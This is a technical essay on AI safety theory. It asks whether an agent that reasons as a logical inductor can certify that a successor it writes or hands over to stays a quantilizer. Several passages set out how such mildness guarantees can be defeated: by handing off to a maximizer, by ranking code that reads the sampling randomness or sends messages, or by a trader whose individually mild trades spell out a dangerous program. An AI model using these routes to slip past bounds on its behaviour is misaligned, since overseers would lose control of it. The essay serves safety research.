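# Using a logical inductor's self-trust to judge whether a successor agent optimizes mildly

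## Logical inductors, quantilizers and the problem of the next agent

A logical inductor, an idea from the study of reasoning with limited computing power, assigns probabilities to mathematical and computational claims and revises them as it computes for longer. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the better part of a trusted distribution of actions, instead of taking the highest-scoring action as a maximizer would. Quantilizers come from work on AI safety, as a way to keep a capable agent from pushing a badly specified goal to extremes. Suppose a parent agent that reasons as a logical inductor is about to leave its decisions to a successor, which may be its own later self or a program it has written. Can the parent tell beforehand whether the successor will keep choosing mildly, as a quantilizer does?

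Published work treats logical inductors' self-trust and mild optimization separately, and no published theorem seems to connect them. Any answer therefore has to be derived from results about each, and it holds only under the assumptions used to connect them.

### Uncertainty without chance

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7 to distinguish logical from empirical uncertainty. Someone who knows how to compute π but has never computed that many digits cannot say whether the claim is true, even though chance plays no part in it. They could find out by thinking alone, whereas no amount of thinking would show which side of a coin is up if it landed out of sight.

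Ordinary probability theory rules out the sensible answer, which is to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. One of its laws is that when A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is something else, the ideal Bayesian must give the claim probability zero.

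A parent that can read all of its successor's source code is in a similar position. The code determines what the successor will do on a given input, or the probability of each action if the successor is randomized, but the parent may not have enough time to work this out.

### Prices, traders and the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each sentence φ of a formal language becomes a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it must both buy and sell. The reasoner receives new information from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of growing finite sets of sentences. In the standard example, the process has produced, by day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.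 This process is deliberately very slow, because the theory is meant to describe a reasoner that reaches the right beliefs before the proofs appear.

A *trader* is a strategy that places an order each day to buy some sentences and sell others. The order may depend on all prices up to that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a small change in the order. The market needs this restriction to handle sentences such as "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents and sellers profit otherwise, so a trader who could switch sharply from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at any price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must reach some price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there. In effect, traders respond to prices only to finite precision, which becomes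 awkward when a parent has to condition on a sharp threshold, such as "given that I will later be more than 99% sure".

A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are those under every assignment of true and false that respects propositional logic and agrees with everything the deductive process has emitted so far. For example, suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process emits the theorem on day t, the trader has at most t/2 dollars at risk. From then on, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

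Shares can count toward a trader's profit even if they never pay out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the disjunction has been proved, the bundle is worth at least $10 on every remaining assignment. A market that kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so the definition also constrains beliefs about sentences that no proof will ever decide.

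A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Their construction merges the traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader stops trading.

A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if some program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, even if finding out whether that sentence is true takes far longer. Suppose a program, prg, takes an enormous time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write for every n, even when the run would outlast a human lifetime. Each such sentence is provable, if only by running the program to the end. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.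 So for large n, the inductor assigns probability close to 1 by day n to the nth run's output being 0, 1 or 2, however much later the run would end. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to believe Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had checked out. If a successor replaces prg and a statement about its mildness replaces "0, 1 or 2", this is roughly the kind of belief the parent wants.

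The weak point is the word "tends", because results of this sort hold only in the limit. They use the notation xₙ ≈ₙ yₙ, read "approximately equal as n grows", which means that the difference between xₙ and yₙ goes to zero as n goes to infinity. A one-sided version, xₙ ≳ₙ yₙ, means that any shortfall of xₙ below yₙ vanishes in the limit. Neither bounds the gap on a particular day, such as day 1,000 or the day the parent has to decide.

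Describing an inductor's beliefs about quantities and about its own future requires two more terms. A *logically uncertain variable* is a quantity that a formula uniquely determines, whether or not the reasoner knows its value. The formula "ν² = 9 and ν > 0" determines the number 3, and "the output of prg on input 7" determines a number that the reasoner may be unable to compute in practice. A *deferral function* f gives the later day whose beliefs the reasoner consults. It must satisfy f(n) > n, and computing f(n) must take time at most polynomial in f(n); n+1 and 2ⁿ both qualify. Since the inductor is a program, its price for a sentence on day f(n) is a logically uncertain variable on day n, so it can have expectations on day n about that price. The self-trust theorems relate those expectations to the inductor's present beliefs, but only in the limit.

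Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources, has poor convergence bounds and makes no decisions. A parent that reasons as a logical inductor therefore still needs a rule for choosing actions.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, proposed such a rule in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of her work, illustrates the worry behind the rule with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash in the process. The agent's utility function leaves out the harm of a crash, and a maximizer is apt to choose actions for which such an omission matters.

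A quantilizer has a base distribution γ over actions, an estimate U of how useful each action is, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the top q of γ's probability, and samples from that part in proportion to γ. For example, γ might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. With q = 1, the agent imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches always choosing the action with the highest U among those to which γ gives any probability.

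"The top q" refers to a share of probability, not a number of actions. Suppose q = 0.01, the highest-ranked action has probability 0.004 under γ, and the runner-up has 0.02. The quantilizer takes the highest-ranked action with probability 0.004/0.01 = 0.4. The runner-up straddles the cut-off, so the quantilizer takes it with the remaining probability, 0.6, and never takes a lower-ranked action. If several actions tie at the cut-off, definitions differ in harmless ways. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, while Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders them arbitrarily.

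Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = γ(a)/q, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action at the cut-off gets a remainder that cannot exceed γ(a)/q. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The quotient Q(a)/γ(a) is the *density ratio*, and for a quantilizer it never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost whatever, including one that nobody thought to write into U. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

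Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If q = 0.01 and the base distribution's expected cost is one millionth, the quantilizer's is at most one ten-thousandth. The bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows what c is.

The converse also holds, because if an agent took any action with more than 1/q times its probability under γ, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the bound. A density ratio of at most 1/q is therefore equivalent to having an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of γ for every cost function. Among all agents that meet this condition, the quantilizer gets the highest expected U because it gives the best actions as much probability as the condition allows.

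The requirement that c be non-negative matters because a γ whose actions have huge hidden harms and equally huge hidden benefits looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey calculates that if the hidden part of the reward averages no worse than −k under γ and never exceeds some ceiling C, a quantilizer may fall short of its expected U by as much as k/q + C(1−q)/q, which is 100k + 99C for q = 0.01. Without a ceiling, the shortfall has no guaranteed limit.

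Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents that maximized the stated reward gamed it every time, and quantilizers did better than those agents by the true measure. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, quantilizers did substantially better only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks, which is weaker support than the paper's abstract suggests. Pinball was one of those two, and it was the only task where the theory offered any guarantee. The quantilizers in these experiments learned only from samples of γ and only approximated the distribution Q, so the theorems did not strictly cover them, and a program called a "quantilizer" may not have a density ratio of at most 1/q.

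Quantilizers may also be impractical. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers them computationally demanding for the advantage they bring, and the LessWrong reference entry *Quantilization* presents the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build. A theoretical tool is enough for judging successors, since the condition on the density ratio makes sense for any agent, however it works inside.

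### When the action is to build an agent

The inequality compares one draw by the parent with one draw from γ. It doesn't limit how hard the parent's creations optimize, and the parent's possible actions may include writing and running a program that maximizes U.

This worry predates quantilizers. A satisficer, which accepts any action that meets some threshold, might well build a maximizer, because maximizing is an excellent way to meet a threshold. MIRI answers that maximizing need not be a good way to *quantilize*. If handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will tend not to do it, even where doing so would raise expected utility.

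How reassuring this is depends on how rarely γ builds a maximizer. Suppose it does so with probability 0.001 and q = 0.01. The density ratio then limits the parent's probability of building one to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The parent reaches that limit if every maximizer-building action ranks in the top 1% by U, which seems likely because a ranking by U should favour building a competent maximizer of U. The bound helps only when the action is rare *compared with q*. If γ builds a maximizer with probability one in a million, the parent does so with probability at most one in ten thousand, but if γ's probability is one in a hundred, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing.

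The cost inequality still holds if c counts everything that follows from an action, including the successor's conduct. But the figure for the base cost was too low. If a running maximizer does harm of size 1 half the time, a γ that builds one with probability 0.001 has an expected cost of at least 0.0005, rather than the one in a million assumed earlier. The bound, which is a hundred times the base cost, is then at least 0.05.

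The base cost is also unusually hard to estimate for this class of actions. When γ comes from human behaviour, the reason to trust it is that people take such actions all the time without catastrophe. Such a γ presumably doesn't include rewriting one's own decision rule to stop being a quantilizer, since people are not quantilizers. But people do write and launch programs, and a γ that imitates them may give a mild program and a maximizing one the same weight. Only U would then distinguish the two, and it would rank the maximizing program higher.

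Even a successor that quantilizes adds risk. If parent and successor each choose with a density ratio of up to 100, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under two independent draws from γ. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

So the parent has reason to consider what the program it is about to start will do, as well as its own choice. The program's behavior is the result of a computation, and the parent is as uncertain about it as anyone is about a distant digit of π.

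### A maximizer with seven bits?

Some critics doubt that mildness of this kind is worth preserving. They argue that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer that may choose only log₂(1/q) bits of output, about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. If q = 2⁻ⁿ and strategies sampled from the base distribution are listed in a fixed pseudorandom order, one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ. One will therefore almost surely appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ, and its place in the list can be given in n bits plus a constant. A maximizer free to choose that many bits can pick that strategy or a better one. Conversely, if the base distribution γ is over programs and gives every n-bit program a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, the best n-bit program makes up a large part of the top 2⁻ⁿ by itself, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. Few safety researchers would trust a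 powerful maximizer merely because its output was short, so the critics see no reason to trust a quantilizer.

However, the equivalence concerns scores on U, and the case for quantilizers rests on costs that U omits. The equivalence also depends on a γ that gives every short program a non-negligible probability. A γ fitted to human behaviour gives many short programs a probability close to zero, and multiplying that probability by 100 leaves it close to zero.

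If the bits only select among draws from γ, the cost bound still holds. Consider an agent that makes N draws and performs the best one. It can perform action a only if a is drawn at least once, which has probability at most Nγ(a). With N = 100, its density ratio is at most 100, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This derivation assumes that each draw follows γ and that the agent does nothing except pick. The 6.6 bits are dangerous when the agent can choose them freely and send them to somebody who will act on them, because γ then doesn't constrain their effects.

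Bits are still a useful measure of how close a quantilizer is to building a maximizer, provided γ is a reasonable base distribution. If γ consists of random motor commands, a robot needs a tiny q to do anything useful, and the 1/q bound is then too loose to help. With a better γ, building a maximizer might have a base probability of 0.001, which puts it about 10 bits away. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply that probability by at most 100, or about 6.6 bits. That leaves 3.3 bits, so the parent builds the maximizer with a probability of at most one in ten.

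## Deciding what the parent has to certify

"The successor is mild" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The *sampling claim* is that the successor's density ratio never exceeds 1/q. The *ranking claim* is that the successor's utility estimates rank better actions above worse ones. The *base claim* is that γ is as harmless as the parent supposes, for example that its expected cost is at most one in a million.

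The parent needs to separate the accuracy of the successor's beliefs from the bound on harm, because self-trust concerns beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to expect its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. A successor uses its beliefs to rank actions, and the bound on harm doesn't depend on how well it ranks them.

### Why the ranking doesn't affect the harm bound

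In a quantilizer, the ranking only decides which actions get probability γ(a)/q and which get none, so no action gets more than γ(a)/q under any ranking, even one an adversary chose.

Suppose γ takes one catastrophic action with probability one in a million, every other action is harmless, and q = 0.01. If the successor recognizes the catastrophe and ranks it last, it never takes that action. If it ranks actions at random, the probability of catastrophe averages one in a million, the same as under γ. If an enemy has put the catastrophe at the top of the ranking, the probability is one in ten thousand, which is the most the bound allows.

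A poor ranking also doesn't affect Carey's limit on how far a quantilizer can fall short of its expected U, although it does lower the expected U. The limit assumes that the hidden reward averages no worse than −k under γ, in which case Carey calls the demonstrations *k-adequate*.

The usefulness lost to a poor ranking depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the successor's estimate of each action's utility is off by at most δ. It maximizes expected estimated utility within the density limit, so by its own estimates it does at least as well as a quantilizer with perfect estimates. For each of the two agents, expected estimated utility differs from true expected utility by at most δ, so the successor's true expected utility is at most 2δ below the quantilizer's.

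The successor's beliefs matter for harm if it relies on them to sample. Suppose it draws actions from γ and rejects every one whose estimated utility is below some threshold, which it chose because it believes that 1% of γ's probability lies above it. If only 0.1% does, its density ratio is 1,000 instead of 100. A successor that has to learn γ from examples may also overestimate how often people take some action, and a fivefold overestimate can raise the density ratio for that action to 5/q. The sampling claim should therefore cover these errors of belief.

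### Allowing for failures

A parent will rarely be certain that the sampling claim always holds. We call a successor *approximately mild* if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it chooses from a distribution whose density ratio is at most 1/q. In the remaining cases it may do anything.

Now let costs run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the worst outcome. The mild part of the successor's behaviour contributes at most 1/q times the base cost, and the exceptional part contributes at most ε, so

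expected cost ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) + ε.

With q = 0.01, a base cost of one in a million and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101. Without exceptions it would be 0.0001, so a 1% chance of failure makes the bound about a hundred times larger. Reducing the base cost would barely lower the bound, since ε accounts for almost all of it. To keep the exceptions from contributing more than the mild part, the parent would need ε to be at most 0.0001.

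The cap on costs is essential. Carey proves that without one, if a strategy gives any probability to an action that γ never takes, some hidden reward that meets the k-adequacy condition makes the strategy's expected performance arbitrarily bad. If the worst possible cost is M instead of 1, the second term becomes εM.

An ε of 1% can mean that a fault appears in 1% of runs, or that the parent assigns a 1% probability to the program not being mild at all. For a single choice, both add the same amount to the parent's expected loss. They differ when the successor acts repeatedly, because a program that was never mild may misbehave every time.

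The parent can also measure the failure directly by adding up the amounts by which S(a), the probability that the successor takes action a, exceeds the limit γ(a)/q. If γ gives an action probability 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the limit for that action is 0.01, and a successor that takes it with probability 0.03 exceeds the limit by 0.02. The total, or *excess*, is at most ε for an approximately mild successor, and it can replace ε in the cost bound. No smaller number would work for every cost function, because the two sides of the bound are equal when the cost is 1 on exactly the actions over the limit and 0 on the rest.

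### Chains of choices

A successor will usually make many choices. MIRI credits Taylor with showing that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and leaves open whether some variant would do better. For a chain of T choices, the single-choice inequality gives one of two bounds, depending on how harm arises.

Suppose first that harm can depend on the whole history. At each step, the successor is at most 1/q times as likely as γ to choose any given action in the same situation. If the world reacts only to what the agent does, its responses have the same probabilities in both cases. Multiplying the bounds for all T steps shows that any complete history is at most q⁻ᵀ times as likely under the successor as under γ, so the expected harm can be up to q⁻ᵀ times as large. For q = 0.1 and T = 3, this factor is 1,000.

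A two-round game shows that this factor can actually occur. In each round the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, γ is uniform, and q = 0.125. An agent that quantilizes each round separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs have probability 1/64 under γ, so if all the harm lies in them, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the expected harm under γ. An agent that quantilizes the two rounds as a single choice samples from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its factor is only 8. Its average score is lower, about 1.67 compared with 1.875, while γ averages 1.

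Carey handles tasks with several steps in this second way, by treating an entire policy as one action. This keeps the factor at 1/q however long the task is, but the base claim must hold for a distribution over whole policies. The successor must also commit to a policy at the start. If the parent hands over to a series of agents instead, each handover may involve a new draw.

The bound is much tighter if harm is a sum of costs, one for each step. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, an action drawn from γ has an expected cost of at most η. The successor's expected cost at that step is then at most η/q, and its total expected cost over T steps is at most Tη/q. With q = 0.1, T = 3 and η equal to one in a million, the total is at most 0.00003. Treating the same harm as a function of the whole history would give a weaker bound of 0.003.

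The words "whatever has happened before" matter because human behaviour may be safe in the situations that humans get into but dangerous in those that a successor creates by its earlier choices. An estimate of η from ordinary human histories would miss this danger.

The assumption that costs add up can also be badly wrong. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, with a fair coin as γ. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The trading program could choose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI. None of its choices is more than twice as likely as under γ, so by the additive bound it is at most twice as costly as tossing coins. But it is certain to produce the dangerous file, which coin tosses would produce with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

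A program that quantilized each trade on its own merits would not do this. But a parent that certifies only the limit on each step's density ratio has not ruled out the dangerous trader. The case also resembles the parent's main worry, because a successor that writes a program one character at a time makes a long series of small choices whose harm comes from their combination.

A less drastic assumption is that each state of the world has a penalty, and the total penalty is the sum over the states the agent visits. The relevant ratio is then how often the successor visits each state divided by how often γ does. If the contents of the file are part of the state, the trader exceeds the limit as soon as the file is complete. If the world has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, and later penalties are discounted geometrically, an algorithm can find the best policy for a given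 trade-off between reward and worst-case penalty. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the world's description, but a description with a state for every possible file would be astronomically large.

Exceptions also accumulate over a chain. If the successor is approximately mild at each step, the chance of at least one exception in T steps is at most Tε. For a harm between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole history, the expected harm is at most q⁻ᵀ times its expected value under the base distribution, plus Tε. If each step instead has its own harm between 0 and 1, the expected total is at most T(η/q + ε).

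### Turning the claims into sentences

A logical inductor can assign probabilities only to claims expressible in its formal language. The theorems about these probabilities also concern sequences of sentences, so the parent needs a sentence for each day n. The sentences might describe one program in a series of situations, or each program in a line of successors.

The sampling claim is the easiest to write. Treat the nth successor as a program that receives a description of its situation and a string of m random bits, and give it a time limit and a default action in case it runs over. The probability Sₙ(a) is then the number of random strings that lead to action a, divided by 2ᵐ. If γₙ is a program of the same kind and there are finitely many actions, the claim becomes

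"q·Sₙ(a) ≤ γₙ(a) for every action a".

This sentence is *decidable*, meaning a finite calculation settles whether it is true. With 200 random bits, the obvious calculation runs the successor 2²⁰⁰ times, which nobody can do. But the sentence is short, since it only has to specify the two programs, the time limits and q. If the parent can generate these quickly for each n, the sentences form an efficiently computable sequence. If every sentence is also true, then all of them are provable, and the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n tends to 1.

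The time limit matters. Without it, the successor might run forever on some random strings, and no finite calculation need reveal this.

A yes-or-no sentence leaves out how badly a successor fails. The excess is a logically uncertain variable between 0 and 1, so the parent can have an expectation for it. Suppose the parent is 90% sure that the sampling claim holds and expects an excess of 0.02 if it doesn't. Its expected excess is 0.002, but if it used only the probability of the sentence, it would have to set ε = 0.1. For an ideal reasoner, the expected cost is at most the expected base cost divided by q, plus the expected excess. A logical inductor's expectations satisfy such inequalities only in the limit.

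The ranking claim can also be stated as a logical sentence if utility is the output of a definite calculation. The successor might use a quick estimate instead of running a slow program that computes expected utility in a stated model of the world. "The estimate is within δ of the slow program's output for every action" is then decidable, and the utility lost through poor ranking is another logically uncertain variable. Whether the model fits the world is an empirical question that calculation can't settle.

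The base claim is hard to treat this way because it concerns costs that nobody has specified. The parent can write a sentence about a particular harm, such as how often γ launches a maximizer, but it has no formula for the harms that U omits by oversight. Carey's k-adequacy is the premise that the teacher properly demonstrates any required behaviour that the stated reward leaves out.

A record of harmless behaviour gives a little support. If n independent draws from γ have all been harmless, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. If all 3,835 demonstrations in Carey's largest set had been harmless, they would support only a rate below about 0.0008, and dividing by q = 0.01 raises that bound to about 0.08. To support a rate below one in a million, the parent would need about three million harmless draws.

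Some harms may also be too remote to show up in such a record. Benefits don't offset costs, so if the distant consequences of ordinary actions are often very good or very bad, γ has a high base cost even though it does no harm on balance.

### What the code can settle

For some successors, the parent can verify the sampling claim by reading a few lines of code. Suppose the program draws N actions from γ, ranks them, and picks one uniformly from the top qN, where qN is a whole number. On average, Nγ(a) of the draws are action a, and the program picks each draw with probability at most 1/(qN). The probability of taking a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. This bound holds however the ranking works, so the ranking code may be enormous and impossible to understand.

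The parent must still check that the ranking code does nothing except rank. If the code can send messages, γ does not limit the effects of those messages. The code must also have no access to the random number that determines the final pick. Otherwise it could place a particular action in the position that will be picked, and the density ratio could rise from 1/q to N. With q = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the ratio could rise from 100 to 10,000.

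Inspection also has to cover the program that supplies the draws. If that program is a neural network trained to imitate people, reading the code shows that the successor samples from the network, but not how closely the network matches γ. A successor trained as a whole to behave like a quantilizer, as Carey's were, has no separate sampling step to inspect.

The parent could test such a successor with a betting game. In each round, a fair coin decides whether an action comes from the successor or from γ. A bettor sees the action and may bet that it came from the successor, winning $1 if it did and losing $1/q if it didn't. If the sampling claim is true, no bettor can expect a profit. If the claim is false, the best possible bettor bets on all the actions over the limit and no others, and its expected profit per round is half the excess. A real bettor may not recognize those actions, though,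 and rare ones take a long time to appear. If the successor takes an action once in ten thousand runs and γ never takes it, that action adds 0.0001 to the excess, and the parent would have to watch about ten thousand of the successor's choices to see it once.

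## What the self-trust theorems say

A parent that cannot settle the sampling claim today may expect to know more about it after computing for longer. Its judgement of a successor then depends partly on how far it trusts its future beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about this kind of trust. Each relates an inductor's beliefs on day n to its beliefs on a later day m = f(n), where f is a deferral function.

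### Putting a price on a quantity

An inductor prices sentences, but a successor's excess is a quantity, so the theorems need a definition of expectation. For a logically uncertain variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

For example, if the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the expectation is 1.8/4 = 0.45. A more familiar formula would multiply each possible value of X by the probability that X lies near it and add the results. But an inductor that has not yet worked out that X has only one value might give high probabilities to several values at once, and this formula could then produce an expectation above 1.

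The definition also lets traders bet on quantities. A trader that buys 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences pays Eₙ(X) in total, and once proofs have settled the sentences, the bundle is worth X to within 1/n. The *indicator* of a sentence φ, written 1(φ), is the quantity that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Its expectation agrees with the probability of φ in the limit, so theorems about expectations also cover probabilities.

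### Expected Future Expectations

Let X₁, X₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1. The theorem called Expected Future Expectations is

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

The left side is the inductor's expectation of Xₙ today. The expression in quotation marks stands for the expectation the inductor will compute on day m, and the right side is today's expectation of that number. The inductor's estimate today therefore matches its prediction of its later estimate. If Xₙ is the excess of the nth successor, the parent cannot keep estimating the excess at 0.01 for successor after successor while predicting that more computation will raise its estimate to 0.05.

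A trader enforces this. Suppose that on infinitely many days the inductor prices Xₙ at 30 cents and Eₘ(Xₙ), its own expectation of Xₙ on a later day m, at 60 cents. The trader buys a bundle that pays Xₙ, sells a bundle that pays Eₘ(Xₙ), and keeps the 30-cent difference. On day m the inductor has some expectation e for Xₙ, so the trader can sell the first bundle for about e. It can also buy back the second for about e, because by then the inductor is nearly right about its own current expectation. The trader ends up with no shares and about 30 cents, whatever the values of e and Xₙ. If it could do this forever, it would exploit the market.

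The published proof starts from the fact that an inductor's expectation of X agrees, in the limit, with its expectation of its own *current* expectation of X. This holds because the current expectation is the output of a program, and running the program proves what the output is. To apply this on day m, the proof builds a new sequence whose mth item is Xₙ if m = f(n) for some n, and 0 otherwise. An efficient procedure must be able to write out this sequence, which requires checking on day m whether m = f(n) for some n. The procedure can do this because a deferral function f can be computed in time polynomial in f(n).

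The proof then addresses how to refer to the later day. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the number has far too many digits to write out on day n, but the program for f and the input n are short. The written-out number and the program with its input provably refer to the same day, so by day m the inductor treats them alike.

Xₙ and "Eₘ(Xₙ)" have nearly equal prices on day m. The proof then uses the Preemptive Learning theorem to show that their prices are also nearly equal on day n. According to this theorem, if the price of the nth bundle always reaches at least b at some point on day n or later, then its price on day n cannot be below b by a fixed margin infinitely often. Likewise, if the price always falls to b or lower at some point, then the day-n price cannot be above b by a fixed margin infinitely often. Since the difference between Xₙ and "Eₘ(Xₙ)" has a price near zero on day m, its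 price on day n must also approach zero as n grows.

The proof of Preemptive Learning uses a trader that buys low and sells high. Suppose a bundle's price falls below b − ε infinitely often and always later rises above b + ε. The trader starts to buy when the price is below b − ε/2, and buys a full unit if it is below b − ε. It starts to sell when the price passes b + ε/2, and has sold everything by the time the price passes b + ε. Each full unit earns at least ε, and because the trader sells every share it bought, its profit doesn't depend on which sentences are true.

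A trader can have a profitable trade available every day and still fail to exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 a day on bundles that it will sell for $2 each, but can only sell the bundle from day n on day 4n. By day n it has spent n dollars and received about n/2, so its debt grows without limit, but a trader only exploits the market if its losses are bounded. They fix this by giving the trader a budget, scaling down each new purchase so that its unfinished trades never put more than $1 at risk in total. Every trade eventually finishes and frees money for new ones, so the profit still grows without limit, though perhaps extremely slowly.

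### No Expected Net Update

Applying the same result to the indicators of an efficiently computable sequence of sentences gives No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)").

A logical inductor's probability today agrees with its expected later probability. Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for new evidence. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 60% chance that tomorrow's evidence will leave her 90% sure that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and a 40% chance that it will leave her 15% sure. She should already be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60% sure. A logical inductor's beliefs also change as it thinks for longer, and the theorem extends the rule to those changes.

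No Expected Net Update expresses only a weak kind of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that its later self will find out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. The later self's probability for φ will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected value is 0.5, as No Expected Net Update requires, even though the reasoner expects its later self to be wrong in either case. A parent with such beliefs should reject a successor whenever the parent's later self becomes confident that the successor is mild.

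### Agreement within selected cases

To exclude such a reasoner, a theorem has to look separately at the cases in which the later self is confident. No Expected Net Update under Conditionals does this with a weight w between 0 and 1, which the inductor's own prices determine. The sequence of weights must be price-generable, and wₘ is the weight on day m:

Eₙ("Xₙ · wₘ") ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ").

Suppose the contrary reasoner uses a weight that is 1 when its later probability for φ is near 1, and 0 when that probability is near 0. In every case with weight 1, φ is false, so the left side is 0. The right side is 0.5, because the reasoner expects a later probability of 1 in half the cases. The theorem requires the two sides to approach each other, so a logical inductor cannot keep holding such beliefs about itself.

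The proof adds little to the argument for Expected Future Expectations. On day m the weight is a known number, so that day's two nearly equal expectations stay nearly equal when multiplied by it. Preemptive Learning then extends this agreement back to day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the theorem with bundles of goods and a weight that picks out the cases in which the inductor will later value the nth bundle at more than 70 cents. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives, roughly,

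E_now(X | E_later(X) > 0.7) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) | E_later(X) > 0.7).

If the inductor learned only that it would later value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its current valuation would match the average of those later valuations.

Dividing by the expected weight can magnify errors. Suppose the two sides of the original formula differ by 0.001. If the expected weight is 0.5, the conditional expectations differ by 0.002. If the expected weight is also 0.001, they can differ by 1, which is the whole range of X. The conditional reading is therefore safe for conditions whose expected weight stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. If a parent thinks it less and less likely that it will become confident in its successors, it may learn nothing from the theorem about the cases where it does become confident.

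### A threshold with a slope

The most useful weight for the parent would be one that is 1 if its later probability exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. But price-generable weights have to vary continuously with prices, and this one jumps. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a *continuous threshold indicator*, which rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width δ:

- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y;
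- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is above y but not above y + δ;
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.95 and δ = 0.02, a later probability of 0.95 has weight 0, one of 0.96 has weight 0.5, and one of 0.98 has weight 1. The indicator gives no false positives, because any weight above zero means the later probability exceeds the threshold, but it undercounts cases just above the threshold. The width δ can shrink from day to day, even as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, but it must always be positive.

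### Self-Trust

The theorem named Self-Trust uses this indicator. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, let pₙ be the threshold on day n, and write αₙ for Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ), where the width δ may also depend on n. Then

Eₙ("1(φₙ) · αₙ") ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ("αₙ").

Loosely, P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p. For example, conditional on later assigning φ a probability above 95%, the inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if its unconditional probability for φ is low.

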